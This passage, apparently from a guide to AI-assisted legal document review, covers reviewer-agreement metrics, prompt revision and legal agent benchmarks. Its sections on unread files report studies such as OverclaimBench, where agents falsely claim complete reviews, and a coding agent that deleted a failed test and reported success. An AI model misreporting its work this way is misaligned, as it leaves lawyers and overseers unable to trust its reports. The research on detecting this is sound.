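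Recall and precision measure one reader against another whose judgments are taken as correct. When it isn't clear which reader is right, researchers often use overlap, also called the Jaccard index. This is the number of documents that both readers mark responsive, divided by the number that at least one marks responsive. The generative tool marked 224 documents in the sample responsive, the expert marked 73, and they had 64 in common. At least one of them marked 224 + 73 − 64 = 233 documents, so their overlap is 64 ÷ 233, or 0.275.

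Unlike overlap, simple agreement counts the documents that both readers reject, so it can be misleading when most documents are irrelevant. The tool and the expert agreed on 831 of the 1,000 documents, although their overlap was only 0.275. A program that rejected every document would have agreed with the expert on 927.

Cormack and Grossman set the Redgrave results beside earlier measurements:

| Readers compared | Overlap |
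|---|---|
| Generative tool and expert, borderline documents included | 0.275 |
| First-level reviewers and expert | 0.322 |
| Generative tool and expert, borderline documents excluded | 0.421 |
| Retired analysts judging the same documents | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| Original reviewers and two new teams, Justice Department inquiry | 0.163 and 0.158 |
| One state archivist judging the same documents at different times | 0.602 to 0.806 |

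By these standards, the tool's disagreement with the expert is ordinary. In the Justice Department inquiry, of the documents marked relevant by either the original reviewers or a new team, fewer than one in six were marked by both. This was true for each new team. The archivist, judging the same documents a second time, changed enough answers that one overlap between the two rounds was only 0.602. A lawyer therefore can't reasonably expect an agent to reproduce an expert's coding exactly, since the expert might not reproduce it either.

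An overlap score doesn't show why two readers differ, and in the Redgrave study the tool and the first-level team differed from the expert for different reasons. The tool marked 224 documents, about three times the expert's 73. Even if it had included all 73, its overlap with him could have been no higher than 73 ÷ 224, or 0.326. Its actual overlap was 0.275, close to that limit, so most of the disagreement came from the tool marking documents that the expert did not.

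The first-level reviewers marked about 124 documents in the sample as relevant. If these had included every document the expert accepted, the overlap would have been 0.589. It was only 0.322, because the reviewers accepted 76 documents that the expert rejected and rejected 25 that he accepted. Being stricter or more generous would not have fixed this. They either understood the test for relevance differently from the expert or applied it inconsistently, and probably did both. S-CAL learned only from these reviewers' decisions, yet it overlapped more with the expert, at 0.361. Software that learns from many decisions can pick up the general pattern without copying every mistake, so S-CAL's higher overlap suggests that some of the reviewers' disagreement with the expert was inconsistency.

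### When the expert changes his mind

After the expert finished his blind coding, the Redgrave team showed him 151 documents that he had coded as not responsive and the tool had marked responsive, along with the tool's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive, and Cameron reports that the expert moved six more to borderline. If the ten count, the sample contains 83 responsive documents, and the expert originally missed 12% of them. The tool's recall rises slightly to 89%, and its precision rises from 29% to 33%.

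Keeling presents this as a benefit of the tool, which directed the expert to documents that deserved another look. He also notes that the expert stood by most of his decisions. Cameron is more doubtful because nobody showed the expert an argument against the documents he had accepted, so his second look could only increase the number of responsive documents. No second expert read the ten documents independently, either. Without these checks, it is unclear whether the tool corrected the expert or just persuaded him.

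The archivist's results show that experts also change their minds without prompting from a machine, so some of the ten changes may reflect ordinary uncertainty about hard documents. The study can't separate that uncertainty from the influence of the agent's arguments, but the difference matters to a firm that plans to use the tool this way. If a supervising lawyer reads the agent's argument before each decision, the lawyer and the agent will agree more often whether or not the decisions improve.

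### A review with closer agreement

The same firm got a much closer match in another study of the tool, published in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*'s *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) issue. Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues took 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, from a closed matter in which a client had answered a regulator's subpoena. They based their prompt on the original review protocol and tested it on small sets of documents before the main run. The tool used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that is now well behind the leading ones.

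In the first set of fifty documents, the tool and the original reviewers disagreed on six, and lawyers who knew the matter agreed with the tool on five. The tool had still relied too heavily on certain industry terms, so the team reworded a sentence in the prompt and added that those concepts alone did not make a document relevant. In a second set there were ten disagreements, and the lawyers agreed with the tool on four. The tool had relied too heavily on a single keyword, and the team revised the prompt again. Because the two sets contained different documents, the rise from six disagreements to ten does not show that the first revision made the tool worse. A set of fifty documents can help reviewers find a bad rule, but it is too small to show much about how well the new rule works.

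For the main run, two lawyers who had led the original review divided the 1,600 documents between them and coded every one. The team told them not to defer to the tool or to the earlier reviewers. They marked 559 documents as responsive. The tool had marked 554, and 469 of these were correct, which gives a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%. (A preprint by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, gave a recall of 89%, but the published version has the lower figure.)

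The tool missed 90 responsive documents. It labelled 69 of them borderline, ten irrelevant and two junk, and it failed to process the other nine. If the team had counted all 368 borderline documents as responsive, recall would have risen to 96.2% and precision would have fallen to 58.4%. If a lawyer had instead read just the borderline documents, which made up 23% of the sample, and judged them as the two graders did, the team would have recovered the 69 responsive ones.

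From these counts, the overlap between the tool and the graders is 469 ÷ 644, or 0.73, compared with 0.421 for the tool's stricter setting in the opioid study. The documents probably explain part of the difference, since more than a third of this sample was responsive, and a subpoena that a company has already answered may be easier to interpret than a test of reckless disregard. The way the team wrote the prompt may matter just as much. The lawyers who settled disagreements during drafting also graded the final run, so the prompt already reflected some of their idea of relevance. The study is therefore a weaker test of whether the tool would satisfy an independent expert. It also gives supervising lawyers who want a review to follow their own judgment a good reason to help draft the prompt.

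### Why issue tags were less reliable

Lawyers often want documents sorted by issue as well as by relevance. The team in the subpoena study adapted its prompt to the ten issue tags the original reviewers had used most. The tool and the reviewers disagreed about at least one tag on 380 of the 1,600 documents. The senior lawyers examined these and agreed entirely with the tool on 167, entirely with the reviewers on 126, and partly with each on the other 87. Before that examination, the overlap between the tool and the reviewers ranged from 0.11 to 0.53 across issues.

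The article gives corrected counts for three issues. The recall and precision below are calculated from those counts, because two of the article's pairs of percentages do not match them.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 3 | Issue 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents tagged by the tool | 93 | 100 | 50 |
| Tagged correctly | 17 | 64 | 50 |
| Tagged wrongly | 76 | 36 | 0 |
| Missed | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Recall | 100% | 89% | 82% |
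| Precision | 18% | 64% | 100% |

A single figure for issue coding would hide these differences. Issue 1 covered only information from 2023, but the tool had no access to the dates stored with each file, so it tagged similar documents from other years. The team could have filtered the documents by date before running the prompt. A clearer definition of the subject would not have helped much. On issue 5, which is not in the table, most of the relevant documents were spreadsheets and charts. Much of their meaning was in the layout, but the tool worked from the extracted text.

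The client's workpapers caused so much trouble that the team abandoned issue coding for them after trying a sample. The company's system had exported each workpaper and its explanatory cover page as separate files. Human reviewers could read the two together, but the tool judged each file alone. It also could not follow links to supporting documents. The extracted text did not show which checklist boxes were ticked, so even a lawyer reading only that text could not have told whether "approved" or "rejected" had been selected.

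An agent that can open neighbouring files and read their dates avoids some of these limits, if it does so. The Journal of Technology Law & Policy study suggests that, before anyone revises the prompt, a lawyer can check exactly what the tool received for a few of the documents it got wrong. If the deciding fact is missing from that input, a better description of relevance will not supply it.

### Revising the standard

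If the agent has the facts it needs to judge relevance, the team should find out how far its members and the agent disagree before the full run. The supervising lawyer, the prompt writer, a first-level reviewer and the agent can each code the same hundred documents separately. If the agent accepts nearly everything the lawyer accepts and many other documents too, the standard should be narrower. If each accepts documents that the other rejects, the lawyer has to explain what the test means, because changing the cut-off would only replace one kind of error with another.

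A purely random sample works poorly for this exercise when responsive documents are rare. Fifty random documents from the opioid set would include three or four responsive ones, too few to reveal the gaps in a prompt. The lawyer should add documents that the agent marks as borderline, documents on which earlier reviewers disagreed, and some that a keyword search finds but the agent rejects. The lawyer cannot use this selection to measure recall, but will find unclear rules much sooner.

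Each disagreement should lead to a written rule that includes the reason for it. In the dismissal case, the lawyer might add:

> A document can be about the dismissal without naming the employee or using the word "dismissal". Include questions about notice, severance pay or handing over work if the manager sent them in the two months before the dismissal, because they may show when he decided to dismiss the employee. Do not include a routine personnel form just because it names the employee.

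The reason helps the agent with cases the rule doesn't mention. If the manager asks in the same period whether a desk will be free in June, the agent has some basis for including that email too. The prompt writer should then try the revised rule on fresh documents, since it could also cover every question about severance pay from an unrelated round of redundancies.

The standard should also include the answers that reviewers receive during the review. In the subpoena study, the two graders used both the protocol and a log of questions and answers from the original review, while the team had based its first prompt on the protocol alone. An agent is most likely to decide differently on the cases in such a log.

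If first-level reviewers will read the agent's selection before it goes out, they need the revised standard too. Otherwise they may remove the documents that the lawyer rewrote the prompt to find. The lawyer could have them code a small set first and compare their decisions with his or her own, as was done with the agent.

The lawyer's own view may change during this process, and some of the changes will be improvements. To reduce the risk of merely being persuaded, the lawyer should decide on each document before reading the agent's reasons. The set should include documents that the lawyer would accept and the agent rejected, so that the reasons could change the lawyer's decisions in either direction. When the lawyer changes a decision, a colleague who has not seen the agent's reasons should also read the document. If the colleague agrees with the new decision, the lawyer can add the change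 to the standard and have the agent relabel the affected documents.

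## Unread files and final reports that conceal them

A clear relevance standard helps only with the documents an agent reads. Agents often leave part of a set unread, and their final reports often omit this. Researchers can measure both problems because the harness records every command the agent gives and all the text the agent gets back.

### How files go unread

Suppose a data room holds 300 sales contracts, and a partner wants to know which customers could leave if the company changed hands. The agent will probably start with a search. Search tools usually cap the number of results to save space in the agent's context, so a search for "terminate" might match 280 contracts but display only 20. The agent won't see the other 260 unless it asks for them.

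Shopping agents make the same mistake. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in online stores that steer buyers towards certain products. On the hardest tasks, the product results ran to 88 pages. In all 50 of its failed attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product when a better one was further down. Agents often said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed attempts, so the statement did not reliably show how far they had looked.

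A narrower search stays under the cap but can miss contracts that use other words. A search for "change of control" will not find a contract that lets the customer leave "if the founders cease to hold a majority of the votes". The agent never sees that clause, whereas in the no-shop example it saw the differently worded clauses and misjudged them. The search result looks the same as it would for a contract with no such clause.

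An agent can also open a file without reading all of it, because many tools return only the first part of a long file unless the agent asks for more. The first pages of a contract name the parties and define terms, while termination and assignment clauses tend to come much later. An agent that reads only the first pages of all 300 contracts can miss those clauses and still truthfully report that it opened every file.

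On long jobs, the context can fill up, and many harnesses then replace its older contents with a summary. If the agent has read only 60 of the contracts by then but the summary contains "sales contracts reviewed, no issues", it may move on to the next folder and leave the rest unread. Details can also change as agents pass them to each other. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, exact values sometimes turned into paraphrases between a planning agent and the agents under it. A notice period of 45 days could become "about six weeks" in the same way, and if the deal closed on day 43, the period would seem to have ended when it had not.

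Finally, an agent may stop before the work is done. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients and allowed them 150 actions per run. Of the 1,053 runs that left required work undone, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished and 219 because it ran out of actions. Nearly all the agents that declared themselves finished had started on the work.

Agents seem to be bad at judging when they have done enough. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents had to use a search tool that kept returning nothing useful. They typically answered on the last action they knew they had, which was the eighth for one group and the sixteenth for the other. The second group searched about twice as often with no more success. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which models relied on signals such as the number of turns instead of checking whether they had found the deciding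 fact. An agent that behaves this way in a data room will stop after a certain amount of effort, whether or not it has read the whole folder.

### The legal specialist that never decided

The opposite failure is rarer and much easier to notice. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with eleven agents in six departments. One is a legal specialist that checks requests against company policy. In one case, it had to decide whether a project met the company's rule on publicity waivers, which people sign before appearing in its audio or video material. Another agent correctly forwarded the request and the location of the evidence.

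The specialist, which ran on Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2-Flash, then read the same policy files over and over instead of examining the evidence and deciding. It opened a document on ethics and escalation 500 times and the publicity waiver policy, which contained the rule it needed, 21 times.

By the end, the agent had used 104,307,660 input tokens and written 24,414. The input total can exceed its 262,144-token context limit because a harness normally resends the whole context at every step, and each repeat adds to the total. Reaching 104 million took at least 398 steps. The policies the agent kept reloading eventually filled the context, and the run crashed without a decision.

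MiMo-V2-Flash is an extreme case. It got 9% of the simpler approval tasks right, compared with 80% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it fell into similar loops on other requests. A supervising lawyer would notice this failure because it produces an error message and a large bill. It is harder to notice that an agent has stopped too early, because its work looks finished.

### Comparing reports with records

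*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents leave files unread and whether they admit it. Each of its five assignments asks for a one-page brief based on a folder of files. The researchers planted 15 defects in the files before running any agents.

| Assignment | Files counted | Size in tokens | Planted defects |
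|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Review of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release payments software | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Work plan drawn from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

The defect in the infrastructure files is that someone has switched off the response to an alarm for a fraud-detection system. The backlog includes a nightly backup that is recorded as successful although part of it has been failing for weeks. Both resemble the problems a lawyer looks for in due diligence, where one line in one file can change the advice.

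Twelve models attempted each assignment 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The prompts gave the agents no reason to hide anything and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if the tools returned at least one of those lines to the agent. A single line in a search result was enough, but a filename in a folder listing was not, so the measure can overstate how much of a file an agent read. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and brief with the coverage figures. It sorted the incomplete reviews into those that admitted the gap,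 those that didn't disclose it and those that explicitly claimed a complete review. It repeated this eight times for every incomplete run and gave the same answer each time for 91% of them.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In those runs, they claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time and admitted it 19.6% of the time. The last three columns of the table cover only these incomplete reviews.

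| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it undisclosed | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
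| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Some of the false claims are flagrant. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules of the payments software, "not a sample", when it had never opened 46 of them. The missing disclosures are harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had left 85 unopened, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the files it hadn't read, so a lawyer who checked its messages only for false statements would usually miss the gap.

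A senior reviewer who has to write one page might well leave some files unopened to concentrate on the riskiest ones, and the benchmark counts that as an honest review if the agent discloses it. In one of its proof reviews, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number from each folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A partner who reads that report knows which folder someone still needs to check.

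The percentages above are shares of incomplete reviews, but a lawyer who has only the final message doesn't know whether the review was complete. The lawyer needs to know how often a claim to have read everything is true. Agents made that claim falsely in 409 runs and could have made it truthfully in at most the 366 runs that touched every file, so at least 53% of these claims were false. Even a true claim may not mean that the agent read every file in full. Among the runs that touched every file, 18% covered less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of the lines, though it still found all three errors.

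### What the unread files contained

The planted defects make it possible to check whether the unread files held anything important. Each run had between one and four defects to find, so the percentages below are percentages of defects, not runs.

| What the agent did | Defects missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
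| Claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. More surprisingly, the agents in the last row, which honestly reported an incomplete review, missed the most.

The table combines five assignments of very different difficulty, so it doesn't show that honest agents are worse reviewers. Admissions were especially common in the proof review, where errors were also harder to detect among so many files. As an invented example, suppose that agents miss 90% of defects in the proofs and 40% everywhere else, whatever they report. If two thirds of the honest reports come from the proof review and only a tenth of the false ones do, the honest agents will miss 73% overall and the dishonest ones 45%, entirely because of the mix of assignments.

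The 1.8 figure has the same problem, because the agents that touched every file also had their own mix of assignments and models. Examining each defect separately gives a more direct comparison. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they had not. Reading the right lines was therefore almost always necessary, though agents also missed defects in files they had read.

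An honest final report can also limit the harm from a missed defect. If an agent misses a termination clause but admits that it skipped the folder, a colleague can read the folder before signing. A false claim to have read everything removes that prompt to check, and the client may first learn of the clause when the customer uses it.

### Why it matters that the files fit

The researchers kept every set of files small enough to fit in the context of each commercial model, so that agents would not have to skip any for lack of room. The security audit took up less than 2% of Claude Fable 5's context. In one run, Fable still opened only 41 of the 100 files, found none of the four defects, and reported that it had read "the full service source".

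Forgetting can't explain the untouched files either, since a file still counted as touched if its text later dropped out of the context. It also doesn't easily explain the false reports, because Fable had so little text to hold that the record of what it had opened should still have been available when it wrote its final message.

The argument is weaker for the proof review because its files would fill 76% of Grok 4.6's context window, the smallest among the commercial models, and the agent's reasoning also takes up space. Smyth and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that context limits affected the open-weight models.

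Legal collections are often far too large to fit in an agent's context. The simulated law firm in Harvey's benchmark holds more than a hundred times as much text as the largest context in the study. With a collection that size, lack of space would be another reason for files to go unread, in addition to whatever made the study's agents skip files they had room for.

### Splitting the reading among subagents

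An obvious remedy is to divide the files among subagents, so that each has fewer to read. In the main experiment, only some models ever did this on their own. Smyth and colleagues therefore ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, using the same five assignments. They told the agent to use subagents for substantive parts of the work in half the runs, and to do everything itself in the other half.

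| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that concealed the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The last row counts both false claims of a complete review and undisclosed gaps. Delegation clearly improved the reading. The share of defects reported rose most for two of the Claude models, from 28% to 54% for Sonnet 5 and from 70% to 96% for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Terra gained less, and its increase in completed reviews may have been due to chance.

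Requiring subagents did not improve disclosure. The agent admitted the gap in 66 of 342 incomplete reviews without subagents and in 12 of 195 with them. The number of reviews in which it concealed a gap still fell, from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. A lawyer who requires subagents is therefore less likely to receive a misleading report, but if files remain unread, the agent will almost certainly not mention them.

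Part of the drop in disclosure may come from a change in which reviews remained incomplete. If subagents mainly finished the reviews in which the agent would otherwise have disclosed unread files, the share of honest reports among the remaining incomplete reviews would fall even if no agent became less honest. The experiment can't separate this effect from a change in behaviour.

Behaviour could plausibly change too, because the main agent receives what the subagents send back and doesn't necessarily see which files they opened. If a subagent reports that it has reviewed the leases after reading half of them, the main agent may repeat the claim in good faith. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. But agents can check these claims. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 gave some of the folders to a subagent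 and confirmed its main findings, including the disabled alarm, before reporting them.

### Why an agent claims work it did not do

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Smyth and colleagues suggest several ways this could teach agents to overclaim.

One possibility is that the grader rewards a convincing report because it cannot verify whether the agent did the work. A report that admits a gap may get a lower score than one that claims to be complete, in which case training would discourage honesty. OpenAI has similarly attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

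Alternatively, the training tasks may have been too easy to reveal the problem. If an agent always finishes short tasks, "report that the work is done" and "report what you did" lead to the same message, so training never teaches the difference. The messages differ only when the agent leaves work unfinished, as it might when a lawyer gives it 500 files. Many training methods also give a whole run a single score, so a successful run reinforces everything the agent did in it, including any unsupported claims.

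These explanations remain largely untested. Smyth and colleagues didn't train any models, and the explanations all predict the same false reports. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks. The first copy's grader would see only the final report, while the second's would also check the report against the record. If the second copy overclaimed much less, that would be strong evidence that the grader's limited view causes the overclaiming.

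Indirect evidence suggests that the problem is hard to train away. OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still concealed the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped a little, since nobody has tested a GPT-5.6 model without it. It may also have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they skipped part of a possible one. Stronger models in both the Claude and GPT families were also about as likely as weaker ones to conceal a gap once they had left one.

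Agents may also lose track of what they have checked. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, gave search agents 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three conditions. Change-of-control clauses are often similar. One might apply only if the buyer is a competitor, the contract is still in its first term and the customer gives notice within 30 days. After each step, another model recorded which conditions the evidence supported and which the agent treated as settled. The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 57% of the questions correctly, but in 52% of its runs it finished with at least one condition unproved or contradicted. About a fifth of its answers were correct even though it had not established every condition, so checking only the final answers would have missed the problem in those cases.

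The researchers then showed the agents an updated list of the conditions at every step. For an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the share of answers with an unsupported condition fell from 76% to 50%, and accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. Forcing the same agent to search for longer instead reduced the share of unsupported answers to 53% but raised accuracy only to 41%. This suggests that the agent often failed because it didn't know what it still had to check. But the list barely helped Tongyi DeepResearch, the stronger agent, whose share of unsupported answers fell only from 52% to 51%. Losing track may explain some false reports, but it does not explain well why an agent would open one proof out of 240 and claim to have read them all.

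### How far the figures apply to legal review

OverclaimBench contains no legal files. Two of its assignments, reviewing proofs and reading through a backlog, are fairly similar to legal review because they involve a large set of written documents. Agents read the smallest share of the lines in those two. Some of the agents in Geng and Liu's legal tasks made similar false claims, so the behaviour is not confined to software, but the rates could still be quite different for contracts or emails.

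The researchers also made the assignments demanding. They used large sets of files in nested folders and spread the evidence for some defects over several files, partly because simpler sets did not reliably lead agents to overclaim. The 67.9% therefore describes long and tedious reviews and is not a good estimate for an agent reading eight contracts. The researchers developed most of the assignments by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models than for others.

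Newer models have since replaced some of the ones tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes it as an upgrade to Opus 5 with gains in long professional tasks. Fable 5 has also had successors, the latest being Fable 5.2, announced in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These models may well read more of the files they are given. It is less clear whether they are also more honest about the files they don't read, since capability made no difference to that honesty within either family.

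The rate appears to be much lower in everyday use. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The 2% figure counts only severe cases, and it is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent had no unfinished work to conceal. OverclaimBench counts every false claim to have read everything, however small the gap, and most agents left its assignments incomplete. In *BABA-Bench*, which also used long tasks, 717 final summaries clearly claimed completion, and 233 of them came from runs that had not achieved everything required.

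Software developers often discover a false report fairly quickly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) covers cases in which the agent later admitted that its report was wrong. Dealing with the problem took the developer an average of 4.3 further messages and about 13 minutes of recorded time. Code that doesn't work tends to produce an error eventually, but an unread contract doesn't, so the lawyer may not find out until after the deal has closed. Somebody therefore has to check a claim of full coverage against the harness's record of what the agent opened before relying on it.

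## Missing issues and invented facts in the finished work

An agent can open every file in a data room and still write a memo that omits a consent deadline or reports a break fee that no contract contains. A lawyer who reads only the memo cannot detect either error. Most of the public evidence on how often agents make these errors comes from LAB, Harvey's benchmark, which grades finished work against detailed rubrics.

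### How LAB grades a deliverable

Experts wrote a rubric for each of the roughly 1,250 public tasks, with about 60 criteria per task and more than 75,000 in total. A language model reads the deliverable and passes or fails it on each criterion. The criteria include checks of single facts, calculations, severity ratings and formatting. A task counts as completed only if the work meets every criterion, and the share of tasks completed is the all-pass rate. For official scores, Harvey keeps a private set of 120 tasks, five from each of 24 practice areas.

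Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report that lists eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or surface after closing. The lawyer also doesn't know which two are missing, so somebody has to reread the contracts to find them, which is the work the lawyer wanted to delegate. The all-pass rate therefore estimates how often the lawyer could have used the work without adding anything.

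All-or-nothing scoring is a poorer measure of how much the work helps. A partner will correct the memo anyway, and a memo that omits one fee may still save a day's work, yet it scores zero, just as an empty file would. A formatting mistake can fail a task just as a missed termination right can. Harvey itself gives partial credit when it trains models. It says it rewarded its Tenet model for the share of criteria it met and the number of legal issues it solved, plus a bonus for a perfect score.

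Some failures also come from the test. Rubrics can require things that the instruction never requested, such as Crestview's consent timeline. Vals AI, which runs its own version of the benchmark, reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set. If each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to complete before then. Vals AI also fixed a fault that prevented the judges from seeing tracked insertions and deletions in contract markups.

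Judges make mistakes too, and all-pass grading magnifies their effect. If a judge wrongly failed one in every 200 criteria that a memo met, a perfect memo would pass all 60 criteria only 74% of the time (0.995⁶⁰). Averaging several judges' scores makes the result steadier, but it would still be too low. The leaderboards list only models, so it is unclear how often an associate's memo would pass.

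Thomson Reuters, which sells a competing product called CoCounsel, complains that pass-or-fail criteria can be too lenient. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of two answers that mention the right legal standard, only one of which applies it to the facts. A criterion that checks for the mention passes both. In the company's own test, experienced attorneys read CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks and judged it stronger than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. That result is not necessarily better than a lower all-pass rate, because work can beat a reference answer and still omit something important.

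### Two leaderboards in November 2026

On Vals AI's version, updated on November 19, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1% of tasks completed and 96.3% of criteria met. Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open each completed 25.0% of tasks. The gap is two and a half tasks out of 120 (the half comes from averaging two judges). The sampling error on each score is about four percentage points, so a different set of tasks could easily change the order.

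Scores have risen quickly. When Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) published *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* in May, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1%. The test has changed since then, so the two figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

A different model, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, leads Artificial Analysis's version with 20.8%. This version checks each deliverable against the source documents for hallucinations, which are statements the model has made up. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero even if the work meets every criterion. Vals AI has no such check, so an invented fact lowers the score there only if it causes the work to fail a criterion.

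Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also run the agents in different harnesses. Vals AI uses Harvey's, which includes ready-made instructions and scripts for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a harness that lacks those scripts, and a rule that each output file must have exactly the name given in the instruction. To judge the work, Vals AI uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Artificial Analysis now uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5.

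Several models appear on both leaderboards. The Artificial Analysis figures are for each model's highest listed effort setting.

| Model | Vals AI: tasks completed | Artificial Analysis: score | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
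| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely invents anything, scores almost the same on both versions and moves from fifth of these six models to first. Wonder loses more than half its score. The hallucination check probably explains much of this, but not all. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher on Artificial Analysis's version even though it invents facts, and Qwen 4 Max meets fewer criteria there (91.2%, compared with 95.7%), a difference the hallucination check can't cause. Vals AI warns that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

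### Why 96% of the criteria means 27% of the tasks

Suppose that every task has 60 criteria, that all criteria are equally hard, and that missing one makes a model no more likely to miss another. A model that meets 96.3% of criteria would then complete a task with probability

0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

Gemini 4 Argon completed 27%, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

The most likely explanation is that misses cluster. Each Crestview issue accounts for at least four criteria, and an agent that overlooks the issue can fail all of them. On these assumptions, Gemini 4 Argon misses about 2.2 criteria per task on average. If the misses cluster, more tasks have none, and the tasks that fail have about three each.

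Rubrics of different lengths would have a similar effect. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60. With independent misses, the model would complete 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or about 25% overall, which is close to the real figure. This example is extreme, but rubric lengths do vary a lot. Harvey reports an average of 50 criteria for the similar tasks it uses in training, with hundreds in the largest. If every task had 50, the expected rate would be 15%. The all-pass rate alone can't distinguish the effect of misses clustering within tasks from that of varied rubric lengths, and the calculation also assumes that the private tasks resemble the public ones.

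Still, the distribution of misses across tasks matters. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Muse Ember meets slightly fewer criteria than Wonder Full (95.5% and 96.1%) but completes more tasks. A lawyer who finds one error in an agent's treatment of a contract should reread everything the memo says about that contract, because the same misreading may have caused several errors.

### More complete or more truthful

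Two models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard have nearly the same score for very different reasons. The last two rows are estimates for 100 tasks with 60 criteria each.

| | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| Criteria met | 96.0% | 90.5% |
| Material hallucinations per task | 1.68 | 0.03 |
| Criteria missed in 100 tasks | 240 | 570 |
| Material hallucinations in 100 tasks | 168 | 3 |

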